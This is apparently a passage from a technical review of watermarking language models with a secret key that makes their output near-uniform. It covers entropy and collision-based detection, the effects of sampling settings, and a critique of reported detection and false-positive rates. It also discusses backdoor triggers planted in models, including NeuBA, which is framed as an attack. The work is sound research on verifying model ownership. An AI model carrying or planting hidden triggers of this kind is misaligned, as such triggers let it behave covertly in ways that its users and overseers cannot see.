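Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek had already analysed this kind of error in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*. Adding 1 to every count amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that all possible distributions are equally likely. In a large vocabulary, nearly all possible distributions have almost the same high entropy. For 50,257 tokens, their formulas give about 10.4 nats, with a standard deviation of only a few thousandths of a nat. The assumption therefore dominates the estimate until the samples cover the vocabulary well. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) makes the same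 point about a wider family of smoothing rules, whose estimates vary little from one set of samples to the next and so look reliable even when they are wrong.

Without smoothing, the estimate tends to be too low instead. An unsmoothed estimate from n samples cannot exceed ln n, the value it reaches when every sample is a different token. That ceiling is 4.6 nats for 100 samples and 5.7 for 300. A standard correction adds (N − 1)/2n, where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, but with 100 samples from GPT-2 that would add 251 nats to an entropy that cannot exceed 10.82. Nemenman and colleagues call this correction a disaster when samples are scarce.

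Still, the unsmoothed estimate is much better here. It separates the two models in the table by 4.6 nats, and an owner does not need the exact entropy to tell whether the key makes a difference.

An accurate estimate would require far more samples. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* that the unsmoothed method needs many more samples than there are possible outcomes to be accurate for every distribution, and that smoothing of this type does not remove the requirement, whatever number one adds to the counts. For each prompt and token position, the best possible methods need on the order of N/ln N samples, which is about 4,600 for GPT-2, up to a constant factor.

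Those figures are for the worst case, and many distributions are easier. Nemenman and colleagues replaced the single assumption with a mixture of assumptions that makes all entropies roughly equally likely in advance. On several test distributions with 1,000 outcomes, the error fell to about 10 percent with as few as 30 samples. They explain that the method gets its information from coincidences, meaning samples with the same outcome.

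### Counting repeats

An owner can also count the coincidences directly. The chance that two independent draws give the same token is

Q = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Q, the probability that two samples match, is useful because of a property stated in *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020): it is smallest, at 1/N, when the distribution is uniform. A set of n samples gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare.

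With 300 samples there are 44,850 pairs. If GPT-2's output is uniform over its 50,257 tokens, the expected number of matching pairs is 44,850/50,257, or about 0.9. Even for a fairly open-ended prompt, where two draws agree 10 percent of the time, the expected number is about 4,500, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. On a service that returns up to 128 completions per request, the limit given on OpenAI's reference page, the owner needs three requests each for the keyed prompt and the plain one.

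A sample of 300 can reveal whether a distribution over 50,257 tokens is close to uniform because the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the number of samples. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (2008) that a test based on coincidences needs on the order of √N samples, where N is the number of possible tokens, and that no test can do fundamentally better. For GPT-2, √N is about 224. Computer scientists call this problem uniformity testing, and Clément Canonne surveyed it and related problems in 2020. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) traces the method to Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron, and shows that counting matching pairs achieves the best possible growth rate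 in the number of samples, √N/ε², where ε is the distance from uniform that the test should detect.

The literature also supplies thresholds. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives a formula for the number of matching pairs above which one should reject the idea that a distribution is uniform:

E + √(E/δ)

Here E is the expected number of pairs under a uniform distribution, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting a uniform distribution. With E = 0.9 and δ = 1 percent, the limit is about 10 pairs.

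These tests start from the assumption that the distribution is uniform, so setting δ to 1 percent limits the chance of overlooking a copy whose keyed output is perfectly uniform. It does not limit the chance of a false accusation, in which an innocent model's output passes as uniform, although that is very unlikely for any model that gives one next token a clearly higher probability than the rest.

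Suppose half of the tokens each have a probability of 1.5/N and the other half 0.5/N. By Paninski's lower bound, no test can reliably tell all distributions of this type from a uniform one with only 300 samples. This hardly matters to the owner, because the entropy of these distributions is only 0.13 nats below the maximum.

Leftover peaks in a marked model's output are a bigger problem. In the earlier GPT-2 example, where one logit is 10 too high and the entropy is 8.1 nats, two samples match about 9 percent of the time. Among 300 samples, that gives about 4,200 matching pairs, so a strict test of uniformity would reject the model even though it is marked. The remedy is again to compare the keyed prompt with the plain one. If the most likely answer to the plain prompt has a probability of 95 percent, the plain prompt gives about 40,000 matching pairs, almost ten times as many.

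The collision entropy, −ln Q, converts the two counts to nats. It never exceeds the ordinary entropy, so it is a conservative measure. It also gives much more weight to peaks, and for this model it is only 2.4 nats. For a uniform output, 300 samples with one matching pair give an estimate of 10.7 nats, and three matching pairs give 9.6. These estimates are rough, but they are much closer to the true 10.82 nats than the unsmoothed method's ceiling of 5.7.

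### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

All these methods assume that the service draws tokens from the model's own distribution. Bahri and Wieting met this assumption in their experiments by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. Many services change the distribution first. A temperature below 1 sharpens it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

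How much this hides depends on how flat the keyed output is. The table compares a perfectly uniform output with the one that has a single logit 10 too high.

| Sampling setting | Entropy, uniform output (nats) | Entropy, one logit 10 too high (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 10.82 | 8.1 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 10.72 | 7.7 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 10.82 | 0.47 |
| Top-k with k = 50 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
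| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

Top-p has little effect on either output because it has to keep tens of thousands of tokens to reach 90 percent of the probability. Top-k has a much larger effect because a distribution over 50 tokens can't have an entropy above ln 50, or 3.91 nats. An owner who set γ at 5 nats would therefore never detect anything. A lower threshold would still work for the uniform output, since a predictable prompt gives an entropy of almost 0 with or without truncation.

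The peaked output is much more sensitive to temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the probability of its most likely token from 30 to 97 percent. Someone who samples from the model would then see one word again and again, as they would after a predictable plain prompt, and the entropy change would be close to zero. Under greedy decoding, repeated sampling fails for every model because each prompt always gives the same text. The owner could still notice that the text is nonsense, for instance from its perplexity under a second model.

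If the owner suspects top-k sampling but does not know k, they can instead test whether the distribution is uniform over some unknown subset of outcomes. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Uniformity Testing* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) studies this problem. For a subset of 50 tokens, its formula gives tens of samples, ignoring constants and the desired precision.

The owner often cannot choose the sampling settings. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's temperature on Amazon's cloud platform must be 1.0 or unset, and top-k is unavailable. Google's model configuration page, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, lists temperature, top-k and top-p as unsupported for the latest general-use Gemini models. A fixed temperature of 1 suits the test well. But a suspect host can secretly truncate the distribution on its own server, so an owner who sees only text should choose a threshold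 that also works under top-k sampling and should try several prompts.

Entropy is harder to measure in models that reason before they answer, because the first visible token follows a hidden passage that differs from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1 is one such model; its "thinking" is always on, according to the AWS page. A sample of 300 first tokens then no longer comes from a single distribution, though the tokens should still agree if the question has one right answer. No one seems to have tested what a near-uniform mark does to such a model, which might never finish its hidden passage.

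### Reading the printed breakdown

Truncation probably also explains why the keyed GPT-2 sample that Masrani and colleagues printed is mostly common words and punctuation. One way to check this is to count repeated tokens. The printed text does not mark token boundaries, so splitting it takes some guesswork, but a plausible split gives 45 tokens, 30 of them distinct.

| Source of 45 tokens | Different tokens | Matching pairs |
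|---|---|---|
| Printed sample | 30 | 19 |
| Uniform over 50 tokens (expected) | 29.9 | 19.8 |
| Uniform over 50,257 tokens (expected) | 45.0 | 0.02 |

The sample looks almost exactly like uniform draws from about 50 tokens. Masrani and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face, whose text-generation software at the time used top-k sampling with k = 50 by default. If all the logits are nearly equal but slightly higher for common words, that setting keeps only the 50 tokens with the highest logits and gives each a probability of about 1/50.

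Another possibility is that the marked model itself put nearly all its probability on about 50 common tokens. To hold 99 percent of the probability, these tokens would need logits about 11.5 higher than the rest. That would add about 0.13 to the mean squared error in the training loss, and 100,000 training steps would probably have reduced that error. The paper's plot of logits is not enough to tell whether this happened, because 50 outliers among 50,257 values would hardly be visible.

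If truncation is the explanation, the entropy of the model's output could have been close to 10.8 nats before truncation, but anyone sampling text from it with the same software could have measured at most 3.9 nats.

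## Results with the right key and with wrong keys

Before any deliberate attack, Masrani and colleagues detected the private key on 96 to 97 percent of keyed prompts with BERT, and on 99 to 100 percent with GPT-2 and Llama 2. Wrong keys reached the threshold on 2 to 5 percent of prompts with BERT, at most 0.2 percent with GPT-2 and 0.2 to 1.5 percent with Llama 2. The mark barely reduced BERT's accuracy but harmed the other two models more.

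### The experiments

In the BERT experiments, Masrani and colleagues played both the owner and the client. As the owner, they marked BERT on BookCorpus. As the client, they fine-tuned all the weights of the marked model on a labelled dataset for three epochs (three passes through the data). They then inserted keys into test samples from the same dataset. They used seven datasets:

- IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative.
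- MNLI and SNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first.
- AG News and 20 Newsgroups contain news articles and forum posts, which the classifier sorts into sport and science or technology.
- PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, and the classifier decides whether they mean the same thing.

The BERT results therefore already reflect how much an ordinary client's training weakens the mark. Masrani and colleagues marked GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on OpenWebText and apparently tested them without any client training, since the benchmarks they chose don't require it and they list fine-tuning settings only for BERT. A fresh mark should be easier to detect than one that has been through fine-tuning, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

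They compared the passthrough layers with several other methods. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adjusts only the numbers that represent a rare word such as "cf", so that a classifier gives one chosen label whenever the word appears. This requires labelled data for the client's task. A second version trains the same word on several tasks at once. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA as an attack. NeuBA links each of its six symbols to a preset encoding, and the client's classifier turns that encoding into a label that nobody knows in advance.

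Full-parameter training keeps the near-uniform target but adjusts all the existing weights and adds no layers or copying terms. For GPT-2, Masrani and colleagues also use a method from Chen, Cheng and Huang in which the model answers the key with a fixed sentence.

### BERT

These are averages over the seven datasets. Unmarked BERT has an average accuracy of 0.935.

| Method | Detection rate | Wrong-key false positive rate | Task accuracy |
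|---|---|---|---|
| PTL-1 | 0.964 | 0.027 | 0.934 |
| PTL-135 | 0.959 | 0.021 | 0.939 |
| PTL-358 | 0.970 | 0.053 | 0.936 |
| Full-parameter training | 0.915 | 0.036 | 0.934 |
| NeuBA, best of six symbols | 0.725 | 0.079 | 0.933 |
| Gu and colleagues, two tasks | 0.357 | 0.075 | 0.935 |
| Gu and colleagues, one task | 0.273 | 0.073 | 0.935 |

Masrani and colleagues summarise their results as over 97 percent detection and under 3 percent false positives, but no single version achieves both. PTL-358 has the highest detection rate, reported as 0.970, though the seven published rates behind that figure average 0.9694, just under 97 percent. With PTL-358, 5.3 percent of wrong keys also reach the threshold. PTL-1 and PTL-135 keep false positives below 3 percent but detect only about 96 percent of keyed prompts.

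Most of the discrepancy comes from PAWS, where PTL-358 had a wrong-key false positive rate of 0.250 ± 0.157. On the other six datasets, it averaged 98 percent detection and 2 percent false positives, which would fit the summary. The next table gives the range across the three passthrough versions for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy of unmarked BERT | Detection rate | Wrong-key false positive rate |
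|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.995 | 0.967–0.971 | 0.006–0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.987 | 0.826–0.991 | 0.000–0.016 |
| IMDB | 0.939 | 0.985–0.996 | 0.003–0.022 |
| SST-2 | 0.931 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.001–0.007 |
| SNLI | 0.914 | 0.979–0.989 | 0.020–0.036 |
| PAWS | 0.898 | 0.903–0.970 | 0.048–0.250 |
| MNLI | 0.881 | 0.941–0.973 | 0.030–0.056 |

The three datasets on which BERT is least accurate also have the most false positives. A likely reason is that entropy has little room to rise when a two-label classifier is unsure of its plain answer, so the threshold has to be low and a wrong key can raise entropy to that level with only a slight disturbance.

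This does not explain why PTL-358 did so much worse on PAWS than PTL-135, which had a rate of 4.8 percent. Random variation in training may be part of the reason. Masrani and colleagues do not say what their ± figures mean, but if they are standard deviations over repeated runs, a typical run of PTL-358 could have had a rate from 9 to 41 percent.

### How much better than the other methods?

The entries in Masrani and colleagues' BERT table do not support the caption's claim of the highest detection and the fewest false positives for all tasks. A passthrough version has the highest detection rate on only four of the seven datasets. NeuBA does better on MNLI (0.988) and 20 Newsgroups (1.000), and full-parameter training is slightly ahead on AG News. Full-parameter training also has the fewest false positives on SST-2, AG News and PAWS, and ties with PTL-1 on SNLI.

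Full-parameter training is the most useful comparison because it has the same near-uniform target as the passthrough versions. On average it detects about five percentage points less than they do, but most of that gap comes from 20 Newsgroups, by far the smallest dataset with about 3,000 samples, where it detected only 63 percent of keyed prompts. On the other six datasets, it averages 96 percent detection and 2 percent false positives, about the same as the passthrough versions. BERT's reaction to the key therefore seems to depend more on the target than on the added layers.

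The method of Gu and colleagues looks weak here partly because Masrani and colleagues tested it outside the conditions it was built for. They marked BERT using PAWS, or PAWS and MNLI, and then tested it on all seven datasets. Gu and colleagues had already found that marks made for a single task work unevenly on other tasks. After marking BERT with IMDB reviews, they detected the mark on 92 percent of samples from SST-2, which also contains film reviews, but on only 31 percent from SNLI and 9 percent from 20 Newsgroups. When they marked it for all three kinds of task at once, the rates were 94, 75 and 100 percent. An owner who knows what clients will do with the model can expect much better results than the averages of 0.273 and 0.357 suggest, but without that knowledge the owner has good reason to prefer the entropy method.

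NeuBA's results depend on how they are summarised. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with five random seeds and reported the best success rate for each label, which for BERT on SST-2 was 93 and 100 percent. Masrani and colleagues took the best of the six symbols and obtained 0.754 ± 0.412 on the same dataset. Again assuming that the ± figure is a standard deviation over runs, a spread that large means that even the best symbol failed on most samples in at least one run. A trigger that sometimes works perfectly may be enough for an attacker, but not for an owner, who has only one stolen copy to test.

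The false positive rates of these two methods also measure something different, because the methods look for a particular label. A false positive occurs when the classifier gives that label to a sample containing a wrong key. A classifier that ignored the wrong key would still do this whenever it chose that label through an ordinary mistake. The figures fit this explanation well. With the single-task method of Gu and colleagues, the classifier's ordinary error rate on MNLI is 11.4 percent and its false positive rate is 13.8 percent. On AG News the two rates are 0.5 and 0.4 percent. Masrani and colleagues removed misclassified samples before running the entropy test, so their own method largely avoided such errors. Its lower false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that it distinguishes keys better.

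### GPT-2 and Llama 2

The table below gives the results for the two text generators, along with their scores on ordinary tasks. For perplexity, lower is better.

| Model | Detection rate | Wrong-key false positive rate | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | BoolQ | SQuAD completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmarked | not reported | not reported | 0.225 | 37.3 | 0.548 | 0.338 |
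| GPT-2, fixed sentence | 0.692 | 0.004 | 0.224 | 41.6 | 0.542 | 0.327 |
| GPT-2, full-parameter | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.216 | 45.1 | 0.138 | 0.326 |
| GPT-2, PTL-1 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.233 | 45.6 | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| GPT-2, PTL-147 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 44.6 | 0.480 | 0.295 |
| GPT-2, PTL-13579 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 | 51.8 | 0.135 | 0.314 |
| Llama 2, unmarked | not reported | not reported | 0.697 | 8.71 | not reported | 0.583 |
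| Llama 2, PTL-1 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.668 | 9.82 | not reported | 0.483 |
| Llama 2, PTL-147 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.654 | 9.83 | not reported | 0.430 |
| Llama 2, PTL-13579 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.654 | 9.88 | not reported | 0.439 |

Detection is close to perfect for every model with a near-uniform target, with or without added layers. This is expected, since the entropy can rise by up to 10 nats instead of 0.69 and no client has retrained the model.

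Wrong keys could still work occasionally, even with a measured false positive rate of 0.000. Masrani and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used for GPT-2. If they used 1,000, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.3 percent, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. On Llama 2, the rate fell from 1.5 to 0.2 percent as the number of added layers grew from one to five. The extra layers might have caused the drop, but each version has only one result, with no measure of spread.

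The fixed sentence did poorly, with a detection rate of 69 percent, though the setup probably made the task harder than necessary. Masrani and colleagues inserted the private key at a random place in the first half of each keyed training passage and the sentence at a random place in the second half. The model therefore learned only that the sentence should come at some point after the key. In the test, the sentence had to appear somewhere in 256 new tokens. Training the model to produce it immediately after the prompt would probably have given a higher rate.

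### What the mark costs

Marking has a negligible effect on BERT's accuracy. The three passthrough versions have average accuracies between 0.934 and 0.939, compared with 0.935 for the unmarked model. The largest fall on any dataset is 1.1 percentage points, for PTL-358 on SST-2. Fine-tuning on the client's data may repair some of the damage from marking, which this comparison would not show.

GPT-2 had no such repair. Masrani and colleagues describe the effect on its performance as "minimal changes". This is fair for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where all three passthrough versions scored slightly higher than the original. But the drop on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, was not minimal. The score fell from 0.548 to 0.378 with one added layer, 0.480 with three and 0.135 with five.

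The marked model's BoolQ score of 0.135 is far below what random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. BoolQ was scored by exact match here, so the model probably often wrote something other than "yes" or "no", rather than consistently choosing the wrong answer. Unmarked GPT-2 was itself barely better than chance, so the drop is little evidence of lost reading ability. But a client whose software expects a "yes" or a "no" would certainly notice it.

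Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 20 to 39 percent. With PTL-1, it rose from 37.3 to 45.6, which means the model gives each correct word about 18 percent less probability on geometric average. This is a substantial loss for a method whose copying terms are meant not to affect ordinary text.

For Llama 2, Masrani and colleagues claim a "minimal task performance drop in most of the tasks". The clearest exception is SQuAD completion, which measures how often the model's continuation contains the answer to a question about a text. The score fell from 0.583 to 0.483 with one added layer and to 0.430 with three, a loss of about a quarter. LAMBADA accuracy fell by three to four percentage points, and WikiText perplexity rose by 13 percent. The Llama 2 results omit BoolQ, the benchmark on which GPT-2's performance had dropped most.

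It is unclear how much of this damage comes from the mark itself. Any further training on OpenWebText could change a model, especially Llama 2, since Meta trained it on a different, unpublished mixture of data. Separating the effect of learning the key from the effect of further training would require a control model with the same added layers and the same 100,000 extra training steps, but no private key.

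Masrani and colleagues also argue that full-parameter training does more harm, so the passthrough layers help preserve performance. The GPT-2 results are mixed on this point. Full-parameter training is worse on LAMBADA, but it gives a lower WikiText perplexity than two of the three passthrough versions and about the same BoolQ score as PTL-13579. The fixed sentence reduced performance on WikiText and BoolQ the least, though its training used half as many samples.

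### What the wrong-key rate measures

The wrong-key rate is the share of test inputs on which the marked model reaches the threshold when each input has a new wrong key.

For BERT, the rate also depends on how Masrani and colleagues filtered the samples. Gu and colleagues test their trigger only on samples that do not already have the target label, since the trigger could not change the label of the others. On a balanced dataset with two labels, this removes about half the samples. For a fair comparison, Masrani and colleagues set their filter's entropy limit so that about the same number of samples remained. The published BERT rates therefore probably describe the more predictable half of each dataset. An owner who does not know the client's task well enough to pick such samples should expect worse results.

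Using a new key for every input makes the average rate more representative, but it hides how much the rate varies between keys. The 25 percent rate on PAWS could come about in two very different ways:

1. Every wrong key reaches the threshold on a quarter of the prompts.
2. A quarter of the wrong keys reach it on every prompt, and the rest never do.

If each wrong key triggers a detection on a quarter of prompts, the owner can reject nearly all wrong keys by using more prompts. Suppose the owner tries 20 prompts and requires at least 15 detections. If the prompts are independent, the private key, with its detection rate of 90 percent, passes about 99 percent of the time, and a wrong key passes about four times in a million. If instead a quarter of wrong keys trigger a detection on every prompt, those keys pass however many prompts the owner tries. The truth is probably somewhere in between,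 and testing each wrong key on many prompts would show where.

The difference matters most to an owner with many clients. With 50 marked copies, there are 2,450 ways to try one client's key on another client's copy. If Llama 2's rate of 1.5 percent for PTL-1 came entirely from a few keys that always work, about 37 of those combinations would point to the wrong client.

The wrong keys in the test are random strings of the same kind as those in training, so the result shows only that the model learned to ignore new examples of a familiar type. Masrani and colleagues did not test strings that nearly match the private key, or other unusual strings that users might paste into a prompt, such as passwords or fragments of code. All the rates may also be slightly too favourable if the threshold comes from the same samples.

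### Unmarked models

The largest gap is in the rows for unmarked GPT-2 and Llama 2, where the detection and false positive columns are blank. Masrani and colleagues already ran both models on the ordinary benchmarks. Inserting the private key into the same test prompts would have taken little extra work and given a first estimate of the false positive rate on unmarked models. Gu and colleagues leave the same cells blank for unmarked BERT.

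Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary models rarely produce near-uniform output. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten requests for one-word answers, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Bruckner sent each request 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times for expensive models, and calculated the entropy of the answers for every combination of model, request and language.

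The median entropy was 1.00 bit (0.69 nats), the same as a fair coin toss. The most common answer typically made up 71 percent of the answers. If the models had chosen evenly, the entropy would have been between 1 and 6.6 bits, depending on the request. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. If models are this predictable when asked to be random, an unmarked model seems unlikely to spread its probability over tens of thousands of tokens because of a stray string.

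But the study cannot replace a test with the key. Bruckner inserted no key or other meaningless string, so there is no entropy change to measure. Bruckner calculated the entropy of whole answers after cleaning, not of the next-token distribution, and with 30 samples the estimate could not exceed 4.9 bits (3.4 nats), even for a perfectly random model. Bruckner also set aside invalid answers, which made up only 2.4 percent of the total but would have included much of any gibberish. The study excluded base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 is a base model, and its output may well be easier to disrupt than a modern chatbot's.

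Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, come closer to the missing experiment because they added irrelevant text to prompts. They asked models for lists such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times per question, and measured the entropy of the pooled items. Putting a random string such as "askfjiwubrc" before the question raised the entropy for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 3.89 to 4.09 on one set of questions and from 3.85 to 4.16 on another. The units are probably bits, which would make the increases about 0.14 and 0.21 nats.

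These two results are identical to the ones for random words in the same paper, including the number of different answers, so one set may be a copying error. But the results for random words on three larger models also show increases, of 0.04 to 0.15 bits. Each repetition used a different word, so the increase also includes differences between the answers to different words, which would not appear in a test with a single key.

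An increase of 0.2 nats would not matter in a test on GPT-2 with a threshold of several nats, but it could matter a great deal for a two-label classifier, whose threshold may have to be about that low. The unmarked-model rate is therefore most uncertain for BERT, which also has the highest wrong-key rate.

An owner could partly solve this problem by also testing wrong keys on the suspect model, as a control. For an unmarked model, the private key is another random string. If the owner tries it along with 99 wrong keys on the same prompts, it has only a 1 percent chance of producing the largest average entropy change. This holds for any unmarked model, however strongly it reacts to random strings. But the 1 percent is an average over possible private keys, and a particular key might disturb many unmarked models more than other strings do. The owner can check for this before using the key by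 trying it on a few public models.

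## How other keyed tests limit false positives

Masrani and colleagues measured how often wrong keys trigger a marked model, but not how often the private key triggers an unmarked one. Designers of other keyed tests have run both controls. Some have also worked on two problems that the entropy test shares. An owner may try many keys on many suspect models, and a dishonest claimant may pick a key that happens to give a positive result on the model.

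### A margin for harmless disturbance

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) protects image datasets instead of models. The dataset's owner stamps a small black-and-white pattern on a tenth of the images and gives each stamped image a label drawn at random from all the classes. A classifier trained on this data works normally on plain images, but its predictions for stamped images are scattered across the classes. No model can predict a random label, so the best it can do in training is to spread its probability evenly. The passthrough layers have the same target, but here the random labels produce the even spread.

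Li and colleagues measure the scatter with entropy. For each true class j, they find what share of the triggered images the classifier puts in each class, and take the entropy of those shares, Hⱼ. Their measure of dispersion is the average over the classes:

D = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) Hⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of test images in class j and N is the total. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, D was 2.25 nats, close to the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. BadNets, a standard backdoor that sends every triggered image to the same label, scored 0. On 50 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, D was 2.72 out of a possible 3.91. There were only 50 test images per class, so even perfectly random labels would have fallen more than half a nat short.

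D is the entropy of labels across many images, while the entropy test uses the entropy of a single output. A classifier that labeled one triggered cat image a truck and the next a frog, each with complete confidence, would have a high D but zero entropy in each output.

The ownership test does not use D at all. The owner picks m images that the suspect classifies correctly and records the probability of the true label without the trigger and with it. A paired t-test then checks whether the average drop exceeds a margin τ, which Li and colleagues set at 0.25:

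t = (average drop − τ) / (s / √m)

where s is the standard deviation of the drops. A large t gives a small p-value, which is the chance of seeing so large a drop if the true average were only 0.25. They used 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet, and ran both controls. The table gives the average drop, with the p-value in brackets. "Correct labels" is a stealthier version of the mark that alters the images and leaves their labels alone.

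| Version and dataset | Unrelated trigger, marked classifier | Real trigger, unmarked classifier | Real trigger, marked classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | −0.027 (1.00) | 0.002 (1.00) | 0.757 (10⁻³⁶) |
| Random labels, ImageNet | 0.128 (0.97) | 0.024 (1.00) | 0.800 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Correct labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.187 (0.97) | 0.017 (1.00) | 0.612 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Correct labels, ImageNet | 0.059 (1.00) | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.484 (0.003) |

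The test gives the right answer in all twelve cases, but some of those answers depend on the margin. In the third row, an unrelated trigger lowered the probability of the true label by 0.187. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.033, so without the margin (τ = 0) the p-value would have been roughly one in ten million and the test would have accepted the wrong trigger. In the last row, the unmarked classifier would have had a p-value of about 0.02, enough for a false accusation at the usual 5 percent level. Unfamiliar patterns slightly change a classifier's output, and a test without a margin will detect that change given enough images. The threshold γ serves the same purpose in the entropy test, so an owner who averages over many prompts should test whether the entropy change exceeds γ rather than zero.

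A p-value of 10⁻³⁶ reflects the variation between images when the trigger and the classifier are held fixed, so it is not the chance of a false accusation. Li and colleagues report only one result for each control, which doesn't show how often another unrelated trigger, or another unmarked classifier, would produce a drop of more than 0.25. Estimating that rate requires testing many triggers and many classifiers.

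### Counting errors by key

In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with tens of thousands of keys. They mark spiking neural networks, whose neurons build up a "membrane potential" and fire when it crosses a threshold. A key consists of a secret input, 64 places in the network and one bit for each place. Training pushes the potential above the firing threshold where the bit is 1 and below it where the bit is 0. To test a suspect network, the owner runs the secret input and counts the matching bits. This requires access to the network's internals, but their method for setting how many bits must match would also work for a black-box test.

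In one test, researchers marked 20 copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights, each with its own key. They then tried 6,000 random keys on five of the marked copies and on the unmarked original. The best match by a wrong key was 50 bits out of 64, so they set the threshold at 51. With the threshold fixed, they tried 30,000 new random keys on all 20 marked copies and the original. None of the random keys reached the threshold, while all 20 genuine keys passed it with 55 to 62 matching bits. Fifteen of the genuine keys were not used to choose the threshold.

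Riaño and colleagues count a wrong key as a false positive if any of the 21 models accepts it, because counting every combination of key and model would dilute the errors. With a shorter training schedule, eight of their 30,000 keys passed, or 0.027 percent. If each passed on just one model, the rate per combination would be 8 in 630,000, or 0.0013 percent. That is 21 times lower for the same eight keys, even though a dishonest claimant needs only one model to accept a key.

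Counting combinations also exaggerates the amount of evidence. The 21 models all descend from one network, so if a key fails on one of them, it will probably fail on the others. This matters for the 3/n rule, which assumes n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent keys all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

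(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When no keys pass, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 3 divided by the number of keys, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 30,000 keys the limit is 0.010 percent, as Riaño and colleagues report. Treating the 630,000 combinations as independent would give 0.0005 percent, which the data cannot support. The 3 becomes 4.7 if one key passes, 6.3 if two pass and 14.4 if eight pass. With 14.4, the true rate under the shorter schedule could be as high as 0.048 percent.

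The limit applies to random keys on these 21 models. Since 20 of them carry a mark, it mainly limits the wrong-key rate and provides little evidence about how an unrelated network would respond.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, apply the same reasoning to unmarked models. They train a language model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, in secret sentence structures. An unmarked model used none of these structures in 100 responses, so they take 0.0295 as the highest plausible rate per response. To judge a whole model from M responses, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the threshold

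M p₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α))

where p₀ is the rate per response and α the acceptable chance of a false accusation. With M = 100 and α = 0.001, this is 2.95 + 18.58, which they round up to 22 responses. An exact binomial calculation would require only 10. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious because it makes no use of the fact that rare events vary little in number.

Both calculations assume that the responses are independent and that the suspect is no more prone to errors than the model behind p₀. The second assumption is risky. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that unrelated models can agree on test prompts because they learned from the same texts or have similar designs, so it sets its threshold using the scores of unrelated models.

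### Decoy keys and the far tail

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for models that control robots. Such a model starts from random noise each time it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The owner mixes this noise with numbers generated from a secret key. The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so it leaves no obvious pattern in the movements. To test a suspect model, the owner records the robot's movements, estimates the noise that produced them and scores how well that noise matches the key's numbers.

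Scores vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to the key. Liu and colleagues therefore also score 32 decoys on each run, which are random keys that played no part in the marking. They subtract the decoys' average from the key's score, divide by the decoys' standard deviation, and add up the results of 16 runs. For a wrong key, the sum should average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 4, the square root of 16.

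An owner could use wrong keys in the same way, as a control for the entropy test on a suspect model. Subtracting the wrong keys' average entropy change from the private key's would remove the effect of putting a meaningless string in the middle of a sentence.

To set a strict threshold, Liu and colleagues scored 1,024 decoys on 300 marked runs and drew 200,000 random groups of 16 runs. A decoy's summed score over a group exceeded 11.8 in one case out of 1,000. For rarer errors, they fitted a normal distribution to the decoys' sums and took the thresholds from it. The private key's sum averaged 38.6, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

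| Threshold | Wrong-key rate | Basis | Distance below the private key's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 | 1 in 1,000 | Counted | 7.7 standard deviations |
| 18.3 | 1 in a million | Fitted curve | 5.8 standard deviations |
| 23.1 | 1 in a billion | Fitted curve | 4.4 standard deviations |

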